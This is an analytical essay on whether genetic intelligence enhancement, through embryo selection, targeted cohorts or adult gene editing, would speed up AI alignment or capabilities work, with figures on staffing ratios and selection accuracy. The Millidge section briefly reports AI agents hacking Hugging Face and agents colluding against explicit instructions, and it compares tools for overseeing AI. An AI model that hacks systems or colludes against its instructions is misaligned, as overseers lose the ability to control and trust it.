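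| Each researcher's chance of solving the problem | Children choose independently | Even chance that the whole cohort rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 48% | 37% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |

When recruits all join or all stay away, a plan loses more if each researcher is likely to succeed. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding, this correlation nearly halves the plan's chance of success. If each has only a 1% chance, the plan loses little, because two of them would hardly ever both succeed anyway. So people who think a few extraordinary minds might be enough, as kman does, have the most reason to worry about correlated choices.

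A shared cause can even help. Suppose the work needs at least ten researchers, perhaps so they can check each other. If a plan produces 6.6 researchers on average and the children choose independently, it would reach ten only about 12% of the time. With the shared cause, it would reach ten about 43% of the time, because the average in the good case is 13.

### Someone nobody can replace

A plan that needs a particular person also gives that person bargaining power. Suppose again that each researcher has a 50% chance of solving alignment. If seven are working on it, one resignation lowers the chance of success from 99.2% to 98.4%. If there is only one, her resignation lowers it from 50% to zero.

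If the plan depends on one enhanced researcher, she could ask for almost anything in return for staying. She might demand more than money, such as the power to decide when AI development restarts or who controls the first aligned superintelligence. Her employers would also struggle to tell whether she was being honest. If she said she needed another five years, or that a design was safe, there might be nobody else capable of checking.

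Science has often coped with the loss of important people. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once he knew that Germany was not going to build an atomic bomb, and the other physicists finished the work. Alexander Grothendieck, who had rebuilt algebraic geometry, was much harder to replace. In 1970, aged 42, he left his institute near Paris over its military funding, and he soon gave up most of his research for political activism. Within four years his former student Pierre Deligne had proved the last of the Weil conjectures, one of the main goals of Grothendieck's programme, by a route Grothendieck had not planned. Grothendieck had spent a decade training people who could carry on, but a lone researcher at seven SDs might have no student capable of taking over.

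One person can still hold up a bigger team if each member is responsible for a different essential piece. In the classification of the finite simple groups, Geoffrey Mason took on one difficult case and left it unfinished in the early 1980s. Other people knew enough to take over, but Aschbacher and Smith didn't close the gap until 2004. Population-wide enhancement helps mainly because it leaves hundreds of equally able people in other careers. They have already turned alignment down once, but some might change their minds for better pay or a more urgent appeal.

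In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the risk of a power grab manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page to the book, adds that people seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. These safeguards suit adult volunteers much better than children, because nobody can judge an embryo's character or raise its intelligence in small steps while watching how it behaves.

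An institution could also try to remove a researcher's bargaining power through a binding contract or a threat. That would make her easier to manage, but she would no longer be choosing her own career.

### The motive to steer children

The fewer children a plan involves, the more it gains by influencing each one. If a funder could raise the chance of one of the twenty children becoming a researcher from 5% to 50%, the chance of ending up with no researchers would fall from 36% to 19%. Doing the same for a second child would lower it to 10%. In a population-wide plan, influencing one child makes almost no difference, and nobody could tell at birth which few hundred of the million children would matter.

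The pressure might look ordinary. A foundation could offer a scholarship that covers computer science but not music, or parents could tell a seven-year-old that the world is counting on her. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists several reasons enhancement might backfire. One is that the parents who use it could be unusually inclined to enlist their children in their own causes, and so push them towards building AI. Parents who fear AI could likewise push their children towards alignment research.

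People have raised children for a purpose before, with mixed results. James Mill educated his son John Stuart to carry on the utilitarian cause. At 20, John Stuart asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realized he would not, and fell into a long depression. He recovered and became the best-known utilitarian of his century, but he changed the doctrine a good deal. László Polgár planned to raise geniuses before he had children. All three of his daughters became outstanding chess players, and Judit became the strongest woman in the history of the game. William James Sidis, whose father gave him a similarly intensive education, entered Harvard at 11, then abandoned mathematics and spent much of his adult life working in clerical jobs and avoiding reporters.

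We remember these families because they were unusual, so they can't show how often such an upbringing works. But Sidis's life suggests that, for the funder with twenty children, pressure could itself be the shared cause that turns the cohort against the work, because children who feel drafted have an added reason to refuse.

### Conceiving a child for a task

Pressure might wrong the child even if it succeeded. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights they can't use until they are grown, such as the right to choose an occupation. Adults can violate these rights by closing off options before the child is old enough to choose. One of Feinberg's examples was a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. He objected to any education that prepares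 a child for only one way of life.

By this standard, higher intelligence looks harmless or even helpful, because it opens more careers to a person. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and three co-authors drew a similar line between traits that are useful in almost any plan of life and traits that suit only some. Selecting for a disposition to do alignment work, as GeneSmith considered, is much closer to what Feinberg feared, and so is raising a child to become an alignment researcher. Critics reply that no childhood can keep every option open. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued that a child who samples everything may miss what comes from growing up deeply committed to something. Her argument is a fair defence of parents who share what they love, but it is less convincing when parents had the child in order to staff a project.

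In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic design itself. He argued that a growing child can challenge her upbringing and break with it, but she can't argue with a choice somebody made about her genome before she existed. She might then find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can reasonably assume the child would agree.

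Defenders of parental choice answer that nobody chooses her own genes, whether they were left to chance or selected by her parents. They add that some effects of upbringing, such as a first language, are almost as hard to undo as genes, and that genes for intelligence don't determine what a person thinks about. These replies are good when parents simply want a clever child, but weaker in a targeted plan, because the child would know that other people had a purpose for her and that she must either fulfil it or disappoint them.

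The closest existing case is the "saviour sibling". In 2000, Adam Nash's parents had him by IVF after a laboratory picked an embryo free of his sister Molly's fatal blood disease that could be a tissue match for her. Doctors treated her with blood from his umbilical cord, and she survived. Many people who were uneasy about this accepted it because the parents wanted Adam for his own sake and the donation placed no burden on him. Alignment work, by contrast, would take up decades of a person's adult life.

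Benson-Tilsen gives parents far more freedom than Habermas does. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that the state should generally leave parents free to choose their children's genomes. Under "altruistic liberty", one part of the proposal, well-informed choices get strong protection if a reasonable person would agree that they aim to give the child a life that benefits others. Parents who selected for a disposition to reduce AI risk could plausibly claim this protection. However, Benson-Tilsen presents the principle as a limit on government, like freedom of speech, rather than a judgement that every protected choice is morally good.

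He also allows exceptions. A state could ban traits far outside the range of human variation on safety grounds, which might cover some attempts at seven SDs. It could also ban making a child so obedient that she can say only what she has been told to say, because he expects enhanced children to grow up and report whether their parents chose well, so that society can correct its mistakes. This safeguard is sensible for a technology that spreads gradually, but it would do little for a targeted cohort conceived in a hurry, since every child might be born before the eldest was old enough to report a problem.

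Population-wide enhancement mostly avoids the objection about conceiving children for a task, because parents would have ordinary hopes for their children and the plan wouldn't depend on what any particular child did. Habermas's argument still applies, since it covers any enhancement that somebody else has designed, and it would apply to far more people. Enhancing a whole population would also put a different kind of pressure on parents. Benson-Tilsen's principle includes a very strong right not to intervene in a child's genome, so under it no government could require enhancement. But if 90% of a child's classmates had an extra 19 IQ points, parents might feel they had little choice.

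### Enhancing adults who already want the work

Many of these problems would shrink if people agreed to the work before they were enhanced. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, by GeneSmith and kman, proposed this in 2023, with a plan to make alignment researchers smarter and "then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment". GeneSmith later wrote in a comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* that the essay was about adults because children probably wouldn't have time to grow up. GeneSmith still thought that unenhanced people working now were most likely to solve alignment, but wanted a plan ready in case there was a pause.

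Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about unenhanced people. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that if today's kind of researcher had a hundred years, the field would choose a plausible-sounding non-solution and everyone would die. If he is right, neither recruiting more people of the same ability nor a long pause would be enough. The essay argues for enhancing the people already in AI safety, though its author would rather have them work on policy and pausing AI than on technical alignment.

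Starting with committed adults would change the numbers a lot. If a hundred of the roughly 1,100 people in the field volunteered and a tenth of those remaining left each year, about 35 would still be there after ten years. The million births with a 12-point gain would supply about two people, even if 1% of the added people chose alignment. Adults can also start from a high level of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that adult gene editing could add at most two or three SDs. That would leave an average person far short of his target, but it would take someone already at four SDs to six or seven.

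But nobody knows how to do it. An editing treatment would have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. GeneSmith and kman would send it through the bloodstream in tiny bubbles of fat, like those in the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Most of these bubbles end up in the liver, and the rest would have to cross the barrier that protects the brain. The treatment would then have to make hundreds of different edits in each cell. For human cells, GeneSmith and kman cite 31 edits with one type of editor and three with a more versatile type, both in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. Another team made eight edits at once with the versatile type, but in wheat.

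Even successful edits might come too late. DCX, a gene that works in immature brain cells, is most active before birth, and its activity has fallen about eightyfold by age 27. Genes involved in connections between brain cells stay active throughout life, so editing them is more promising. GeneSmith and kman assumed that half of the intended edits would succeed in a typical cell, and that those edits would have half the effect they have in an embryo. They also allowed for smaller losses from editing errors and from variants that the tools can't safely reach, which left about 21% of the benefit. Using the genetic data available in 2023, they calculated that perfect edits in an embryo would add at most about 30 IQ points, which implies about 6 points for an adult.

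They argued that better data could change this completely. With test scores and DNA from 3 million people, their model predicted that 2,500 edits might raise an adult's IQ by more than 100 points. Benson-Tilsen's ceiling is less than half that, and both figures are guesses, since nobody has raised an adult's intelligence this way. The studies behind the model compare people who have had different genes since conception, so they can't show what happens when someone's genes are edited at 35. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen still favours reproductive methods. He thinks they are quite likely to work and can be justified by disease prevention alone, though he concedes that they can't help anyone already alive.

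A treatment that worked might change what the volunteers care about. GeneSmith and kman rely on what they call "black box biology", which means changing genetic variants known to affect test scores even when nobody understands how they do so. Some of those variants might also affect ambition or sympathy for others. GeneSmith notes that the genetics of personality is harder to untangle than that of intelligence, because genes interact more and researchers need larger samples. A volunteer's opinions could also change for ordinary reasons. After becoming much more able, she might find her old arguments about AI risk unconvincing, or lose interest in a problem she had worked on for ten years. When she consents to the treatment, she can't promise what she will want afterwards.

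The risk of value drift depends on the method. Benson-Tilsen is most worried about it in brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer. The deeper parts of the brain carry much of what people value, and they are harder to model accurately. Engineers would have to fill in missing details by trial and error, and might create a mind that thinks well but has different values. Gene editing starts from a working brain and would probably alter it much less.

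If every volunteer had the same treatment, a harmful side effect could affect them all and damage a large part of a very small field. Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to raise intelligence slowly would help, because untreated colleagues could watch for changes after each step and stop the process if they saw any. But slow enhancement would require repeated doses, and GeneSmith and kman warn that the immune system may learn to attack the treatment after the first dose. The volunteers would also need to be free to decline. In a field with about 1,100 jobs, a researcher whose employer and closest colleagues all favoured the procedure might find it hard to say no.

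## Whether added ability would go to safety or to building AI

Most of the careers that an enhanced person might prefer to alignment, such as surgery or music, would leave the risk from AI about where it was. Capabilities work would raise it, if advocates of enhancement are right about the danger. A plan therefore reduces the risk only if:

Alignment entrants × benefit each > capabilities entrants × harm each

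Suppose that ten enhanced people go into capabilities work for every one who goes into alignment. The plan then breaks even if each capabilities researcher does a tenth of the harm that one alignment researcher can offset.

### The ratio of capabilities staff to alignment staff

The latest detailed count of the safety field is still the 1,100 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted 373 people working on safety at four AI companies. They were about 3.4% of the companies' staff, so roughly 10,600 employees did other work.

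The table applies these figures to a plan that sends 100 enhanced people into alignment. It gives the net effect in units of one alignment researcher's work.

| Who counts on each side | Capabilities entrants per alignment entrant | Net effect if harm is a tenth | Net effect if harm is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies' other staff, against the whole safety field | 5 | +50 | −400 |
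| All of the companies' other staff, against the whole safety field | 10 | 0 | −900 |
| All of the companies' other staff, against the companies' own safety staff | 28 | −180 | −2,700 |

The first row allows for the many employees who sell software or handle contracts. But counting only the four companies leaves out many capabilities researchers, including those in China and in universities. If 50,000 people worldwide did capabilities work, the ratio would be about 45 to one, but nobody has a reliable figure. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that existing measures often lump together AI-related jobs that need very different skills. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured companies' published research instead, but its author warns that this may have little to do with the share of effort that goes to safety.

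If one capabilities researcher does as much harm as one alignment researcher offsets, a plan needs more alignment entrants than capabilities entrants, but in every count of today's staff, capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers. There is a reason to consider the lower figure of a tenth, though. If the percentage by which each field grows is what matters, one extra person enlarges an alignment field of 1,100 by about ten times as large a percentage as a capabilities field of 10,600, so each capabilities researcher would do about a tenth of the harm that an alignment researcher offsets. If enhanced people then divided between the two fields as people do today, both fields would grow by the same percentage and the effects would cancel. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal about early adopters expected roughly this result and called it a wash.

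The harm would be smaller still if AI companies had a fixed number of posts, because they would have hired somebody anyway and an enhanced recruit would add only the harm that her extra ability allows. Safety organizations seem to have fewer substitutes to choose from. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers up to $503,000 a year and still can't find enough people, according to Business Insider reporting summarized in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wants its staff of 35 to grow many times over and says that the obstacle is talent, not money. MATS turns away most of its applicants, so the shortage is probably of people with the right skills rather than people willing to do the work. But AI companies also compete hard for exceptional researchers and can create posts for them, so replaceability may do little to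 reduce the harm from the most able recruits.

### Benson-Tilsen's reasons for expecting a benefit

In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, gave several reasons to expect enhancement to lower the risk. One is the reversal test, under which critics must explain why today's level of ability is the best one.

He raised an objection himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws, professional norms and habits of oversight have adapted to people of today's ability, so a fast change up or down might disrupt them. Today's level could then be the best one for the time being, just as the best side of the road to drive on is the one a country already uses. Bostrom and Ord also accept transition costs as a possible answer to the test. The objection is stronger against a sudden jump in ability than a slow rise, because institutions could adapt to a slow rise as it happened.

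tsvibt also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, a safe AI takes more understanding than one that merely works. People who don't care about safety can also learn by trial and error, whereas people who do care may get only one try with a superintelligence and must work out the theory beforehand. Extra brainpower should therefore help the careful side more.

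But a problem that needs more ideas also takes longer to solve. Suppose that researchers have one important idea a year, that AGI needs ten more, and that aligned AGI needs those ten and another 20. AGI would arrive in ten years and a way to align it in 30. If enhancement doubled the pace, they would arrive in five years and 15. The dangerous gap would shrink from 20 years to ten, but AGI would still come first. The argument is much stronger with a ban. If building AGI were banned for 20 years, doubling the pace would mean that researchers found a way to align it five years before the ban ended, rather than ten years after.

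Nuclear physics gives some support to the hope that theory can replace dangerous trials. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942 without an accident, after calculating how it would behave. However, the team had also built about 30 smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. It isn't clear that AI researchers can similarly learn from weaker systems how a superintelligence will behave.

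### Whether seeing the danger makes people stop

tsvibt hopes that abler developers would see the danger and stop, because he thinks that self-deception becomes harder as a risk becomes more concrete, and that understanding makes risks concrete. People who know how HIV spreads recoil from a used needle, although they can't see the virus.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, described how he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out, which fits the claim that a vivid danger is harder to ignore. But it took new evidence to change his mind. Before then, his ability had not protected him from motivated reasoning.

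Many developers already see the danger and keep building AI. 金融界 reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first major stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, which accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be heading for catastrophe.

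Coxon thought they stayed in their jobs out of fatalism. They assumed the race would go on anyway, so they tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, blames competition, because falling behind would hurt any one company too much. More capable developers in the same race would face the same choice. They might be better at agreeing to stop, but that would work only if their rivals agreed too.

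When private doubts don't stop developers, tsvibt expects pressure from many abler critics to help. Some of this pressure already exists. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within the companies.

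The critics are among the best informed, yet the companies have kept building more powerful models. This only partly tests the argument, because experts are still divided and the critics are not obviously more able than the people they criticize. A population-wide gain of 12 points would not create a clear difference in ability either. That would take a group far more able than today's best researchers, and nearly all of its members would have to agree.

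tsvibt has a general reply to people who fear that enhancement would mostly help AI developers. If society reliably turns added ability into added danger, he says, then that is a grave problem in itself, and solving it will take more brainpower. He doubts the sincerity of critics who don't try to solve it. But the critics could be right whether or not they are sincere, and the added brainpower might make the problem worse before anybody used it to find a solution.

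### How a general rise in ability could favour AI developers

The LessWrong author who wanted families worried about AI to adopt enhancement first conceded part of the case against it. If AGI is a very long way off, it is harder to build than it now looks, and a population that slowly became abler would be more likely to build it. The author thought this would make unaligned AGI more likely unless the abler population also coordinated on a large scale, which the author did not expect. In such a future, alignment would also gain better researchers and more public attention, and the early adopters might give it a head start.

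*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons why coordination could fall behind. Explaining the danger to voters and negotiating rules mostly takes legwork and time, which clever ideas can't replace, and most of the people involved would be too old to have been enhanced. Researchers might also become able to evade rules faster than regulators could enforce them, as sometimes happens with taxes. A small advantage for AI developers could then have a large effect.

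A shutdown of frontier AI would not remove this problem. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides capabilities research roughly into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas with a lot of money and computing power, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find the large data centres that Red work needs by their demand for electricity and chips, but people can do Blue research on ordinary computers, and it is hard even to define what a law against it should prohibit. Blue research also depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would probably speed it up more. If the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares want took effect, fewer enhanced people might go into capabilities work, but those who did would be doing Blue research, which is harder to stop.

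*HIA and X-risk part 2* concludes that alignment research gains most from extremely able people, while capabilities research also gains from moderately able ones. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, and a new training method often works with many existing designs. Alignment researchers have few such experiments and must understand many known constraints before they can see where to look for a solution, so extra people are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

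If that is right, a weak population-wide method looks much worse. Suppose that alignment research requires an IQ of 160 and capabilities research only 145, and that 1% of sufficiently able people enter alignment and 10% enter capabilities. A uniform 12-point gain across a million births would add 655 people above 160 and 12,550 above 145, or about 6.6 alignment researchers and 1,255 capabilities researchers. That is about 190 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher. A hundred targeted children, all above 160, would add one alignment researcher and ten capabilities researchers. Those ten might each do more harm than researchers with an IQ of 145, but the ratio is 19 times better, even though the targeted children are no more interested in safety than anyone else.

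### Whether enhanced people would be harder to control than AI

The blogger Beren Millidge warns that enhanced people could be a threat whatever careers they chose, a danger the net-benefit condition leaves out. People have built-in drives for power and status, and clever sociopaths can hide their plans. AI developers can read a model's written reasoning, choose everything it learns from, test copies of it and restore an earlier version, but nobody can do these things with a person. People also differ, so raising one trustworthy genius would not guarantee success with the next. Selecting embryos for good character would require knowing how genes affect personality at extremes nobody has observed, and each experiment would take about 20 years.

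Millidge concludes that if researchers can't align an AI even with all these tools, they have no hope of aligning enhanced people. Society would also face both problems, because the enhanced generation would still have to align AI.

Part of this argument depends on scale. Millidge imagines a society that spends a trillion dollars a year on creating 10 million greatly enhanced people and comes to rely on their decisions. A few thousand enhanced researchers among billions of people would have much less power. Good tools also haven't given developers reliable control over AI. Benton cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Bengio describes agents colluding against explicit instructions.

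*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* answers Millidge's claim that the only clear advantage of enhanced people is that they would arrive later. Its main argument is that a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built, so slightly modified people raised in similar societies should end up with similar values. An AI would differ much more from existing human minds. Human enhancement would also be slow enough for governments to respond, and brain size and the number of useful genetic variants would limit it. Enhanced people would grow up in different families and countries, and no company would control them all. Since they would need the same air and food as everyone else, they would have less reason than an AI to make the planet unlivable.

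These are good reasons to prefer modest enhancement to superintelligence, but they are less convincing for people at seven SDs, because the argument from similarity gets weaker with each further change. The essay also condemns a future in which the enhanced kill everyone else, but considers it important that this future would still be human. That is an unusual standard, and it is unlikely to reassure people who aren't enhanced.

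In the discussion below the essay, one commenter would accept that 1% of enhanced people might be psychopaths, because the others could deal with them and because psychopaths would also want alignment solved. At that rate, a group of a hundred children would have a 63% chance of including at least one psychopath, and a million would include about 10,000. A larger group is safer if the majority can restrain the rest, but more dangerous if one person could cause a disaster. The same commenter would feel comfortable leaving the future to about ten clones of themselves, each two to four standard deviations more able. Each clone could have different edits, so that no single mistake distorted all their values.

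### Whether safety work inside AI companies helps

The net-benefit condition assumes that people can tell alignment work from capabilities work. In October 2026, Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wants more people to join organizations such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Benton had already moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR.

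The dispute is older than Bengio's appeal. In the comments on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, someone asked whether it would really be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on safety, and whether critics would prefer these jobs to go to less capable or less worried people. If the companies would fill the posts anyway, a careful person who leaves may make the work worse. If they struggled to replace her, her departure could slow them down, but it might also leave fewer people checking a dangerous model.

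Whether a plan does good or harm can depend on which researchers count as working on safety. Suppose that all 373 people in Olson's tally are among the 1,100 in the safety field, and that their work mainly helps the companies release models faster. Counting them as capabilities researchers instead leaves about 730 people in the safety field and raises the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10 to 15. If each capabilities researcher does a tenth of the harm that one alignment researcher offsets, a plan that would have broken even at the old ratio does net harm at the new one. For every 100 people the plan adds to alignment, the net harm equals what 50 alignment researchers could offset.

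An enhanced generation would face the same disagreement. A young woman who grew up determined to make AI safe might take a job at a frontier company, and the people who had hoped for her help would disagree about whether her work there contributed to safety.

### How each plan affects the ratio

Under a population-wide plan, the ratio of AI builders to safety workers among the enhanced children would be whatever it is in society when they choose their careers. The plan's supporters can improve that ratio only by changing conditions for everybody, for example by banning frontier AI development or paying more for safety work. tsvibt hopes a richer and healthier society would help, because he suspects that unhappy childhoods push some clever people into building AI. He doesn't know whether this is true of 4% of AI builders or 40%. Even if it were 40%, and a better society steered all of them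 into other work, the ratio would fall only from 10 builders per safety worker to 6.

A targeted plan can choose which families to start with. Suppose that the children of parents who worry about AI were three times as likely as other able people to enter alignment and a third as likely to enter capabilities work. Among them, the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers would be about 1.1, down from 10. The plan would then do a lot of good if a capabilities researcher did a tenth of the harm that an alignment researcher offsets, and slightly more harm than good if the harm done and the harm offset were equal.

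But parents who worry about AI often know many people who build it. In the study of American inventors, children tended to take up the technologies of the adults around them. If growing up in such a circle tripled a child's chances of entering each field, the ratio would stay at 10, and any net harm would triple. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology might also be unusually optimistic about technology and hostile to regulation. That could make the ratio worse.

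Choosing the families also conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's own approach. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access, partly because restricting a strong method to morally suitable people seems impractical and unfair. It also treats open access as a stricter test of enhancement, since nobody can defend enhancement by promising to give it only to good people. Early adopters might still be a select group for a while, but anyone who shared this view would have to give other families access as soon as possible.

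Even with a much better ratio of safety work to capabilities work, a single person could still be a risk. If each of a hundred children at seven SDs had a 3% chance of doing capabilities work, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. kman wants people at that level because one of them might solve a problem that nobody else can, but one might also discover the missing idea for AGI, perhaps working alone on an ordinary computer.

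## How soon and how widely each plan could work

Enhanced people can't help or harm alignment until they grow up, and the oldest are probably about three. Heliospect began offering selection for intelligence in early 2023, so its first customers' children won't be old enough to do research until the mid-2040s at the earliest. The selection available to their parents could add only a few IQ points.

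### What embryo selection can do now

At least two companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, offer to test embryos for intelligence, according to Live Science (2026). The 14 IQ points that Nucleus advertises come from a technical document it published in September 2026. The company calculated an average gap of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

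Parents should not expect to gain the full 14.3 points, because without the test they would not have picked the worst embryo on purpose. Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* that customers should look at the expected gain, which is the average difference between a child from the top-scoring embryo and a child from one picked at random. The expected gain is about half the gap between the top and bottom embryos, because a random embryo is, on average, in the middle of the range. By Nucleus's own method, the expected gain from ten embryos is 7.2 points. For five embryos, which is about what one IVF cycle produces, the gap is 10.8 points and the expected gain is about 5.4.

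Researchers can overestimate even the expected gain if they calculate it from unrelated people. Turley and colleagues gave an example using a score for years of education. The highest scorer among ten unrelated people would get 1.55 more years of education than a random member of the group, or 1.36 more after allowing for the different environment in which IVF children grow up. For ten embryos from the same parents, the gain falls to 0.53 years, about a third of the original figure. One reason is that siblings' scores vary less than strangers' do. The other is that people with high scores tend to have educated parents who encourage them to study, so the score partly predicts what kind of home a person grew up in, which would be the same for all of a couple's embryos.

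The best test of a score is therefore whether it predicts differences between siblings. Nucleus used data from about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and reported that its score explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. By the formula used earlier for real scores, 19% implies a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other.

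But academic researchers have found weaker prediction. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) studied 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins in Britain. About half of the scores' predictive strength for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, which don't help parents choose between their own embryos. For height, the scores kept most of their strength within families. Lin and colleagues report that the best published score explains 11% of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people. If a score that good lost half its strength within families, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.7 IQ points, and the best of five about 2.

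The developers of another commercial score report that it loses only about 12% of its predictive strength within families, but they keep the algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers treat measurement error in the tests. *How to Make Superbabies* notes that when people take UK Biobank's short test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61, compared with 0.9 for a good IQ test. Correcting for this noise makes a genetic score look more predictive. An outside analysis that Komando mentions puts the gain from Nucleus's test at about 5 points. A fair estimate of the gain from selection today is perhaps 2 to 7 points.

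Nobody has checked these predictions against the children themselves. Nucleus launched its service in June 2025, so the first children are still babies, and their adult IQs will not be known until the 2040s. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

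Parents also can't predict much about their own child from a modest average gain. Siblings typically differ by about 12 IQ points. Even if selection raised the average by 5 points, the chosen child would turn out less intelligent than a randomly picked sibling more than a third of the time. This is a problem for a plan that depends on particular children, but not for a population-wide plan, which only needs the average to rise.

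Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, use "snake oil" to describe what companies offer for most traits and diseases, though they expect accuracy to improve. The description seems about right when a couple has been promised a clever child, but too harsh for the method itself, which probably does raise average IQ slightly. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that scientists are divided, while professional bodies call the companies' promises premature and reckless.

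Selection may also have side effects. Turley and colleagues calculated that selecting embryos for educational attainment would raise a child's risk of bipolar disorder from 1% to 1.16%. The increase is small for one family, but across a million such births it would mean about 1,600 more people with the disorder.

### Who would use it

Embryo selection requires IVF, which accounts for about 2% of American births, according to Komando. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, so IVF has taken 48 years to reach that share, even though infertile couples had a strong reason to want it.

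The population-wide plan can start now, but only in a form that achieves almost nothing. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, of which some 72,000 would be through IVF. If embryo selection raised all of those children's IQs by 5 points, six or seven more people with IQs above 160 would be born each year. If one in a thousand of them went into alignment research, the country would gain one alignment researcher about every 150 years.

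Many families cannot afford IVF with embryo screening. Martschenko and Trejo put one IVF cycle at $15,000 to $20,000, and most couples who have IVF need three or four cycles. That comes to $45,000 to $80,000 before any screening, though fertile couples might need fewer cycles. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, while Nucleus sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000.

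The need to collect eggs limits both how much embryo selection can raise IQ and how many people will use it. A woman takes hormones for about two weeks, and doctors then often collect 10 to 15 eggs, or fewer if she is older. Some eggs don't fertilize and some embryos stop growing, which leaves few to choose from. Most couples who could conceive without help would probably not go through this for 5 IQ points.

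The scores also work less well for much of the world, because most of the research has studied people of European ancestry. In Turley and colleagues' example, the gain of 0.53 years of education falls to 0.35 years for embryos of East Asian ancestry and 0.23 for those of African ancestry. A small cohort could recruit families for whom the scores work best, but a population-wide plan would give many parents less than half the benefit. Collecting more diverse genetic data would help but will take years.

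Law and medical opinion are further obstacles. Singapore does not permit this kind of embryo screening, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*. American companies can sell it, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer it. The society also considers selecting for traits such as intelligence to be outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

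Public opinion is more favourable than these restrictions might suggest. In a survey published in August 2026, 65% of 735 American adults were willing to test embryos for low IQ, compared with 79% for heart disease (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2026). In the full study, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026), people also chose between pairs of embryos. They relied on medical and non-medical information to a similar extent, and Chinese participants answered similarly to Americans.

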